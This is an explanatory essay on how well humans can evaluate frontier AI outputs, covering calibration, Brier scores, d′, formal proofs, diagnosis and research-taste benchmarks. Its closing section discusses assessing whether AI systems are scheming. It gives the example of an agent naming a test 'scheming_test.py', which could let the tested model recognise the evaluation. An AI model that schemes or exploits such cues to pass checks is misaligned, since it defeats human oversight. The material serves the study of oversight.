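# The limits of human evaluation of frontier AI outputs, and the domains where people can still judge

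## What it means to evaluate an AI output and to be calibrated

Human evaluation of AI means having people judge an AI system's output, such as whether an answer is correct, a summary is good, or an action is safe to allow. The evaluator can be a hired rater, a specialist, a committee or an ordinary user, and increasingly it is another AI system. Some judgements can be scored against a ground truth, meaning a fact or a later outcome, but many have no ground truth, or none that arrives in time to help. This mattered less when people knew more than the machines they were judging. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a fraud-detection model, which was good if it matched professional fraud analysts. Developers now often have to assess models that outperform them, which Huyen compares to a student marking the teacher's solution.

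### Where people judge

In training, raters say which of two outputs they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred kind. In testing, people write the answer keys for benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and grade by hand the outputs that a key can't settle. A computer can run generated code against test cases, but no comparable test exists for the quality of an essay. The developer's staff then read the test results and decide whether the system is fit for release, which is a judgement about millions of outputs that nobody has seen yet. Once the system is in use, programmers, editors and doctors review individual outputs, or a person must approve an action before the system takes it. A reviewer's mistake at this stage lets one bad output through, whereas a mistake that a rater makes habitually in training can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

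Using human evaluations to train a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers had trained agents on human ratings for years, mostly on small problems, before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r. The predicted probability that the contractor prefers clip 1 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). The agent then trains to earn high predicted scores, and the contractor compares new clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and they only had to recognise good behaviour, which is easier than demonstrating it or writing a formula for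 it. The fitted model included a 10% chance that any given response was random, because people were assumed to err at some constant rate even when the difference is plain. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to language models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to instructions of all kinds.

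Scalable oversight originally meant making effective use of limited human oversight in training, according to the 2016 definition cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). A person with hours to spare could judge an agent's work well, but nobody has hours to spare for every training example. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used the term for a harder problem, supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Both problems are still open. For the first, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a fast-spreading solution in which cheaper AI judges take over routine oversight, although these judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee. For the second, researchers have proposed methods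 such as debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge. *Comprehension Audits* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The workers were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Verdicts counted as right if they matched the labels of other, high-quality human raters, so the ground truth was itself a human judgement, presumably a better one. Ground truth is often set this way, which limits what an accuracy figure can show.

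Without a ground truth, researchers usually fall back on agreement, the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Agreement on preferences is moderate. The raters who supplied the training data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two options. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the figure was about 73%. The researchers on that project agreed among themselves on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them find the better summary, or someone may have given in. The agreement rate can't be used to tell which happened, and on fuzzy tasks, those without clear criteria, there may be no fact that would settle it.

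Evaluators can agree closely and still all make the same mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to test a model with the same group of raters who trained it, since a good result shows that the model has learned to please these raters, but not whether they capture what anyone cares about. The researchers had reason to worry, because they and their hired raters picked the same sample on 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries. The same caution applies to AI judges. Huyen reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, more than people agreed with each other, but adds that a judge can be highly consistent and still repeat the same error.

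Calibration concerns the confidence an evaluator attaches to a verdict. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition. A judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of propositions assigned a given probability that turn out true equals that probability. Of the outputs an evaluator calls 80% likely to be right, 80% should be right. If only 70% are, the evaluator is overconfident, and if 95% are, the evaluator is underconfident. A single wrong answer does not show that an evaluator is miscalibrated, because calibration is measured over many judgements. In the studies the paper reviewed, weather forecasters were well calibrated and most other people were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

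Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a chatbot's help. The help raised average accuracy from 57% to 75% and average confidence from 54% to 80%, but the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) rose from 6 points to 12. On a second task, timed reading comprehension, accuracy rose and the calibration error fell from 17 points to 7. With results from only four people on each task, these estimates are imprecise, but they are enough to show that neither accuracy nor calibration can be inferred from the other.

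### The evaluator who always says 90%

Suppose 90% of an AI system's outputs are right, and an evaluator gives every output a 90% chance of being right. The evaluator is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because they rate wrong outputs the same as right ones. They lack discrimination, the ability to tell good outputs from bad.

Forecasters met this problem long ago. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring weather forecasts by their squared error. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the score is

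B = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for both outcomes and so comes out twice as large.) The score is "proper", which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains as follows: a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by stating anything other than an honest best estimate.

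The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, slightly adapted, one sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k has nₖ forecasts, all stating Pₖ, and the event happens in a fraction fₖ of them. The overall frequency is f. Then B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

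- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)², the gap between what the forecaster stated and what happened. Despite its name, this term is a penalty, and a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero.
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)², the extent to which the forecaster's groups differ from the average. This is discrimination as it appears in the Brier score, and it lowers the total.
- uncertainty = f(1 − f), which depends only on the cases and not on the forecaster at all.

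The evaluator who always says 90% has one group, in which P₁ = f₁ = f = 0.9. Reliability is 0, resolution is 0, and uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the score is 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. In a similar example from Brier, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time. He warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) states that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative.

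### Hits, false alarms and d′

Many reviewers simply approve or flag an output without stating a probability. The natural way to measure their discrimination then comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and flag 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones.

| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Total |
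|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Approved | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, the share of errors caught, is 60/100 = 0.60. The false-alarm rate is 45/900 = 0.05. The sensitivity index is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here z(0.60) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.05) ≈ −1.64, so d′ ≈ 1.9. A reviewer who flags outputs at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore a d′ of 0.

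Accuracy barely reflects the reviewer's skill. The reviewer judges 915 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, or 91.5%, while someone who approves everything without reading it scores 90%. But the review cuts the error rate among approved outputs from 10% to 4.5%, since only 40 of the 895 are wrong. Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on what the outputs are for.

Both rates have to go into the calculation because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look like a perfect detector, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The index, d′, also separates ability from strictness. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe a reviewer as forming an impression of each case, here how suspicious an output seems, and saying "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average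 impression for wrong outputs and the average for right ones, in standard deviations. If our reviewer lowered the threshold and flagged 20% of the right outputs, the same d′ would imply catching about 85 of the 100 errors. Only 2% of approved outputs would then be wrong, but 180 good ones would be held up. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faults as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a change of threshold, so a remedy for failing eyesight would miss the main cause.

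The index assumes that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. It also needs a fair number of cases. For a reviewer with a d′ of about 1.6, tested on 100 wrong and 100 right outputs, Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.25, which is too large to detect a small decline in d′.

The same reviewer can also attach a probability to each verdict. If the reviewer says "about 96% likely to be right" of every approved output and "about 43%" of every flagged one, both statements are calibrated, resolution is about 0.026, and the Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.064. If the reviewer instead claims certainty both ways, 100% and 0%, the score is 0.085, barely better than the 0.09 from saying 90% every time. The reviewer detects errors equally well in both cases, so a supervisor with records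 could correct the overconfident numbers by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency. That correction would not help an evaluator who always says 90%. Zhu and Ebert, specialists in checking weather forecasts, state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

### Calibrated about what?

Besides their confidence about an output, a person reviewing AI work has beliefs about their own skill and about how often the AI is right. Each of these can be well or badly calibrated independently of the others.

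Psychologists study the second kind as metacognition. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, review ways of measuring how closely a person's confidence tracks their accuracy from trial to trial. The distinction between calibration and discrimination applies here too. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes confidence as discriminating if it is higher on correct choices than on incorrect ones, and as calibrated if its average matches average performance. *Skill and self-knowledge*, a study of unskilled people's tendency to overrate themselves, relies on a further distinction between skill at a task and insight into that skill, which have to be measured separately. Asking people how well they monitor themselves is unreliable, as the title of *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* indicates.

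The third kind is trust in the machine. Jain and colleagues adopt the idea from earlier research that appropriate reliance means matching trust to what the system can objectively do. Both too little trust and too much worsen the result that the person and the system produce together.

These beliefs affect one another, as the reviewer from the table shows. Suppose the reviewer knows that 10% of the AI's outputs are wrong but believes they catch 90% of the errors, when they actually catch 60%. They will expect about 1.2% of approved outputs to be wrong, but the real share is 4.5%. If they instead know their own catch rate but think the AI errs only 2% of the time, they will expect about 0.9%. Two mistakes can also cancel out. A reviewer who believes that the AI errs 20% of the time and that they catch 82% of the errors will expect 4.5%, the correct figure, and will look calibrated about approved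 outputs until a new version of the AI changes the error rate.

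## When AI is the better judge, and when it is not

People often judge work they could not have produced. A buyer can tell whether a new phone makes calls, holds its charge and takes decent pictures without knowing how to design a chip. If AI outputs were generally like phones in this respect, reviewers could keep catching an AI's errors however far its abilities exceeded their own. Much of the hope for human oversight of advanced AI depends on the claim that checking is easier than doing.

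### Is checking easier than doing?

Mathematics has the clearest examples of answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a number with several hundred digits can take an enormous amount of computing, but a computer can multiply them to confirm the answer in a fraction of a second. Similarly, a vaccine is hard to develop, but a placebo-controlled trial shows whether it works, even if the staff who run the trial don't know why. Managers also pay specialists for work they couldn't do themselves, and can usually tell eventually whether it was any good.

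The objection is that people can easily see whether these goods serve their purpose. The owner of a small firm who hires a programmer to build a customer database can easily check only the features they thought to ask about. They will notice if the program is slow or keeps crashing, but they will not notice if it stores passwords unencrypted. They also have no idea how much faster a good programmer would have made it, and cannot tell beforehand which applicant is the good programmer.

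Phone buyers also have help from rival engineers, who take new models apart, and from regulators, who test them. Placebos easily mislead patients, who rely on licensing and on doctors who can tell when another doctor is talking nonsense. Perhaps delegation works mostly because the work is standardised and experts watch each other. If so, a lone non-expert with an unfamiliar product gains little from the supposed ease of checking. Before controlled trials, a king could offer a fortune for a smallpox remedy and still have no reliable way to pick out the one that worked.

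Someone can judge a large job without understanding all of it if others can measure its parts. The head of a phone company doesn't have to understand antennas, because engineers can test the signal. A defender of the claim can answer that most large jobs break down this way, but the method works for an AI output only as far as somebody can name the parts and the measurements, which takes knowledge of the field. An evaluator who delegates that job must still judge whether the measurements are good ones, which may be no easier than judging the output.

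People can reliably judge some kinds of AI output but not others. They can do so when they are able to carry out a test that covers what they care about, even if the AI system is better than anyone alive at producing that kind of output. Prime factors meet this condition, and so does a school timetable that must have no clashes.

Other outputs are hard for anyone to check. A plan for containing AI systems that don't exist yet can't be tested quickly, and an AI may be no better than a person at judging it. Human judgment is weak in such cases, but there may be nothing better.

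A different problem, evaluation asymmetry, exists when an AI system judges outputs better than its human evaluator does. Given the same outputs, the AI catches more of the errors at the same rate of false alarms, so its d′ is higher. Showing this asymmetry requires separate evidence, because a system can be good at producing work without being good at judging it, or the reverse. A system might write proofs that no mathematician could find, although anyone with the right software can check them. A small model that writes poor research plans might be good at telling other people's good plans from their bad ones.

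Whether anyone can establish an asymmetry depends on the task. A crisp task has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts agree about it. A fuzzy task has unclear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree even after reading the same material carefully. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) count mathematics and software engineering among the fields with crisp measures. They place many questions in AI safety research outside those fields because that research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems. Many jobs mix the two. Whether a program passes its tests is crisp, but whether next year's programmers will find it easy to change is fuzzy. Crisp tasks are not always easy to check. Whether a patient has a particular rare disease is a crisp question, yet a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for years. Researchers can score the person and the AI on a crisp task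 against the same ground truth once they have it, but on a fuzzy task they have to use somebody's opinion as the answer key.

### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof is the clearest case of easy checking. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which the user writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. This check requires no insight into the subject, and it works the same way whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof, even if the proof is too long for anyone to want to read.

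In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Its research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

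The conjecture is about polynomials that take n inputs, each +1 or −1, and always give a result between 0 and 1. The influence of an input measures how much the result changes, on average, when that input flips. Under the conjecture, if the polynomial has degree d and its result has variance ε, at least one input has an influence of at least a fixed power of ε/d, up to a constant factor. This bound is powerful because it does not depend on n. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs.

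Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what people intended. Suppose someone translating the conjecture into Lean wrote "for every n there is an exponent such that" instead of "there is an exponent such that for every n". The altered statement has a proof of a few lines. The influences of the n inputs always add up to at least ε, so one of them must be at least ε/n, and for any single n we can pick an exponent large enough to push the bound below ε/n. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but people would learn nothing about quantum computers from it.

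A mistaken definition is harder to spot, because the theorem can look correct while one of its words means something else. So a person who knows the field still has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and check Lean's list of the axioms the proof uses for any extra ones. This person can make mistakes, but the job is far smaller than checking the proof. Software tests can also misstate what is wanted, and they cover only the cases that someone thought to include, whereas a proof covers every case in its statement.

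### Better at diagnosis is not yet better at checking

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean, and it is easy to confuse evidence about who does the work better with evidence about who judges it better. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that used simulated cases to test MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks for information about a patient, requests tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references reached it in 36%, and physicians without them in 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were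 generalists working alone. The study did not include specialists, who would handle many of the hard cases in a hospital.

The study compares people and AI at making diagnoses, not at checking them. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may see that it explains both the rash and the fever once it appears in the system's output, and may know of a blood test that would confirm it or rule it out. To find out whether physicians could usefully review MAI-DxO, researchers would have to show them its diagnoses and record how many wrong ones and how many right ones they rejected.

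The scores are still a reason for caution about overruling the system. The system is wrong in 17% of the hard cases, so the physician alone can be right in at most 17%. Because the system's overall score is 47 points higher, the share of cases in which it alone is right must be 47 points larger than the physician's share. Even if the physician alone is right in the full 17%, the system alone is right in 64%, which is nearly four times as many. This ratio applies to a physician who works independently and then disagrees. One who has seen the system's diagnosis, thought about it and still objects might do better.

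### Sorting research ideas

Two studies from 2026 tested the ability to judge research proposals, a fuzzy domain. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether a model could learn to judge ideas from what journals had published. They took 120 recent articles from 19 management journals, which specialists on their team had sorted into four tiers from "exceptional" to "limited", and reduced each article to a pitch containing only the research question and theoretical framing. People and models then guessed each article's tier from its pitch. The fine-tuned model in the table is Qwen3-4B, a small model trained further on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers.

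| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which occurred on 31 of the 120 pitches for the editors. Ties were probably more common on the harder pitches, so leaving them out is more likely to raise the editors' majority-vote score than to lower it. Individually, the editors averaged 36.2%.

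This model, then, predicts journal tiers better than these editors do, but it is much less clear whether it is the better judge of research ideas. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for how the field rates work, not as the truth about its quality. Where an article is published depends partly on its methods and results, which the pitches left out, and on which reviewers it gets. Gong and colleagues note earlier research finding that journals favour incremental work over novel work. If they do, a model that has learned this preference scores higher for it, while an editor who recognises the merit of an unfashionable idea scores lower. The model had also been trained on thousands of examples labelled with the correct tier, whereas the editors judged eight pitches each and had no such training.

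The form of the question also mattered a great deal. When asked to assign tiers, six of the 11 frontier models never used the lowest one, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier. When asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%, not far behind a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at 84.3%. The frontier models could often tell the better pitch from the worse one but could not match the field's cutoffs between tiers. The editors seem to have had a similar difficulty. They agreed on tiers barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but agreed moderately about which pitches ranked higher. Gong and colleagues did not report a pairwise test of the editors, so 41.6% may understate the editors' judgement, just as 31.1% understates the frontier models'.

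The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy than the editors' was. An editor's confidence, career stage and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy, while the fine-tuned models' most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average across the eight social sciences in the study. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest letting a model decide the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to people. That would save a lot of reviewing time, but it would also apply the journals' old preferences to pitches that no person would then check.

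Such a model also needs a continuing supply of human verdicts. A version trained on articles published between 2015 and 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The version trained on older articles assigned pitches to the top tier about 50% too often, because competition for places in the best journals had since increased.

### Matching the opinions of researchers

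Baig and colleagues treated researchers' own preferences as the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

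Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement across all judgements afterwards was 49%. Where the researcher reported strong confidence, however, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 83%, but left fewer than 20 pairs. To get more, Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals written for different research questions, using each proposal in at most ten pairs. This produced the 92 pairs of the TASTE benchmark, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. A stricter estimate, based on only the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, is 83%.

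The filtering made the labels more reliable by discarding the close cases. A research manager choosing among all the proposals has to judge the close cases too, so the 53% figure may be more relevant there.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but it cannot reveal how future AI systems will behave, and there may be no correct way to weigh novelty against the chance of success.

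On the filtered pairs, the models that Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026 matched the labels between 41% and 60% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. It erred partly because, like other models, it gave too much credit to proposals that answered the research question in the prompt, despite instructions not to dwell on it. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it matched only about four of the other 18. The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because the researchers behind the human estimate had discussed their scores with a colleague and the models had not.

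In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models, and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two scored near chance and one below it. These results don't establish that the models can't judge research. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20, so a score slightly under 50% may be bad luck. A score well below that would mean that the model's choices carried information about the labels, and reversing every choice would beat chance.

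The model's score also depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, that every researcher finds it with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so an agreement rate of 0.77 implies a q of about 0.87. A flawless judge would match the labels 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Under these assumptions, a score of 50% would still mean that the model could not tell good proposals from bad ones.

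But the mistakes are probably not independent. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme or one research centre, and people who work in the same circles may share tastes that explain some of the 77%. If the labels recorded only fashion, even a perfect judge could score at chance. Nothing suggests the labels are that bad, but the scores alone can't rule it out. The rerun does support the narrower conclusion that these models cannot yet stand in for the researchers who supplied the labels.

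Evidence from a more clearly defined question supports the same conclusion. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether the experiments in a proposal could properly test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them using the reviewers' soundness scores, keeping only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. The models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but the share of sound proposals they recognised fell from 91.8% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

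If a rejected unsound proposal counts as a hit and a rejected sound one as a false alarm, these averages imply a d′ of about 0.75 with the ordinary prompt and 0.5 with the strict one. The strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The ICLR reviewers had seen whole papers, including the results, so Ho and colleagues also had 12 machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labelled unsound. These figures are good evidence that AI judges were too lenient, at least up to the generation of Claude Opus 4.6, but they do not show that a person would have done better at the same task.

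### A reviewer whose objections are mostly wrong

As AI systems improve, their errors become rarer and often harder to spot, which changes how likely a reviewer's objection is to be right. Suppose the reviewer who caught 60 of the 100 errors in 1,000 outputs now checks 1,000 outputs from a new version of the AI, which contain only 20 errors. The reviewer catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 49 correct outputs.

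| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 49 | 53 |
| Approved | 16 | 931 | 947 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reviewer still flags 5% of the correct outputs but now catches only 20% of the errors, down from 60%. Their d′ has fallen from about 1.9 to 0.8 because the remaining errors are of a kind they seldom notice. Of their 53 objections, 49 (92%) are mistaken. Much of this would have happened even if the reviewer still caught 60% of the errors. They would then find 12 of the 20, and 49 of their 61 objections (80%) would be mistaken.

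The harm from mistaken objections depends on what happens to a flagged output. If the outputs are yes-or-no verdicts and the reviewer reverses each one they flag, they remove 4 errors and create 49, so the total rises from 20 to 65. If a flag only holds the output back for a second look, the mistaken objections cause 49 delays, which a hospital might gladly accept to stop 4 wrong drug doses. Acting on every objection is worthwhile only if the benefit of correcting one error is more than about 12 times the harm of interfering with one right output (49 divided by 4).

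The flags are still somewhat useful, because about 7.5% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 1.7% of the approved ones. An organisation with time to recheck 53 outputs should therefore start with the flagged ones. This second check could keep most of the benefit of flagging and avoid most of the harm, provided that the checker can tell the 4 wrong outputs from the 49 correct ones. If the AI is the better judge, the checker may have to be an AI, with a person suggesting where it should look. A calibrated reviewer would think each flagged output about 92% likely to be right, even though it looks like a mistake.

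## Why perfect calibration is out of reach

Calibration alone takes little skill, as the evaluator who always says 90% shows. Foster and Vohra proved a stronger result in 1998, which Foster and Hart (2022) recall in *Calibeating*: a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, without knowing anything about weather. The method needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, and some randomness in choosing each forecast. A calibrated record therefore doesn't prove expertise, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out.

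A supervisor with a record of outcomes can also correct the probabilities given by an evaluator who discriminates well but is badly calibrated. A rain forecaster can do this day by day, replacing each forecast with how often it rained on earlier days with the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration penalty, for any weather and any forecaster.

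Perfect calibration is out of reach in the sense that nobody can have an evaluator known to be calibrated, with useful discrimination, on the outputs that matter. Those are the outputs for which people depend on a verdict because the right answer is late, expensive or unobtainable, such as a plan for containing a future AI system. An evaluator may happen to be calibrated on them without anyone being able to tell. An evaluator who always says 90% would be calibrated if 90% of the outputs were correct, but would not help anyone tell the good ones from the bad. The claim applies to AI evaluators and panels as well as individual people, but not to weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained.

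Five arguments support the claim that perfect calibration is out of reach, but only the one about perception rests on a theorem. The other four depend on how people produce, select and check outputs, so they are stronger in some fields than in others.

### Outputs that look alike get the same verdict

An evaluator can judge an output only by what they perceive of it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, turns this into a lemma. Let P(s) be what the evaluator perceives of output s, including everything about the output that can affect the verdict, whether the evaluator reads it, measures it or looks it up. A verdict, a stated probability or a warning flag is then something the evaluator works out from P(s), so we can write it as f(s) = g(P(s)) for some rule g. The lemma is that two outputs s and s′ that look the same to the evaluator get the same verdict:

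if P(s) = P(s′), then f(s) = f(s′).

The proof takes one line. If P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)), because g has the same input both times.

Suppose 100 outputs look alike to a reviewer, and 80 of them are sound. The reviewer's best estimate is that each one has an 80% chance of being sound. This estimate is calibrated, but its Brier score on these outputs is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and any other probability would score worse. A reviewer who approves all the outputs accepts 20 unsound ones, and one who rejects them all loses 80 sound ones. Thinking harder about the same impression does not help. Tossing a coin for each output does not help either, because the coin is unrelated to soundness and about 20% of the approved outputs would still be unsound.

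The lemma limits discrimination but leaves calibration possible. Calibration, however, depends on what share of similar-looking outputs are sound, which the reviewer can't see. If a new version of the AI produces only 60 sound outputs in every 100 of this kind, and they look the same as before, the reviewer will still say 80%. The reviewer can't warn anyone about this either. Mahran notes that an honest report about one's own blind spots is also based on what one perceives, so it is the same whichever of the two outputs one has seen.

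In one of Mahran's examples, a judge marks worked solutions by the final answer alone. If the answer is a single digit and the reasoning is either valid or flawed, there are 20 kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only ten. Each of the ten groups contains a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. No marking instructions, however long, can help a judge who reads only the answer tell the two apart.

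But the judge could also read the reasoning, run a test, compare two outputs side by side or ask a colleague, and each of these changes what the judge perceives. Mahran accepts this. A judge who reads only the answer and a second person who reads only the reasoning can together tell all 20 kinds apart. Perception is also more graded than the lemma assumes. A reviewer may feel slightly uneasy about unsound outputs without knowing why, which would give them a d′ a little above zero.

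This is a good objection to any claim that a particular kind of error must stay invisible forever. But the limit remains, because even a better-equipped evaluator will normally confuse some sound outputs with unsound ones. Only someone who can tell those outputs apart can identify them.

### Answers come in for the wrong cases

We can check an evaluator's calibration only on outputs whose correctness we later learn. If those outputs differ from the rest in ways that affect how often the evaluator is right, good calibration on them does not show good calibration on the rest.

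For example, an evaluator gives each of 1,000 outputs a 90% chance of being right. Within a year the answers come in for 600 of them, and 540 (90%) turn out to be right. Of the other 400, only 280 (70%) are right. The evaluator looks perfectly calibrated on the 600 outputs with known answers, but only 82% of all 1,000 are right.

Such a gap would be unsurprising. Reviewers find out sooner whether they judged correctly when a task is short or clearly defined, or when someone notices a failure. Users report a program that crashes, but one that miscalculates tax slightly may go unreported for years. People also rarely try out rejected outputs, so mistaken rejections usually go unrecorded.

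Calibration is hardest where a direct test would be dangerous. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the plan of using AI agents to do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. The plan requires what the paper calls an overall safety assessment, a calibrated probability that the next system is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The direct test would be to give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and then have to judge how much these reveal about whether the system is scheming.

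Bowkis and colleagues grant that science has survived much bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Repeated attempts usually expose such mistakes eventually, especially where hypotheses are easy to test. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

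Most people's experience of checking also comes from human work, and AI agents may make mistakes that people don't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a file name that could reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer who has successfully checked colleagues' experiments for 20 years may never have had to look for such a leak.

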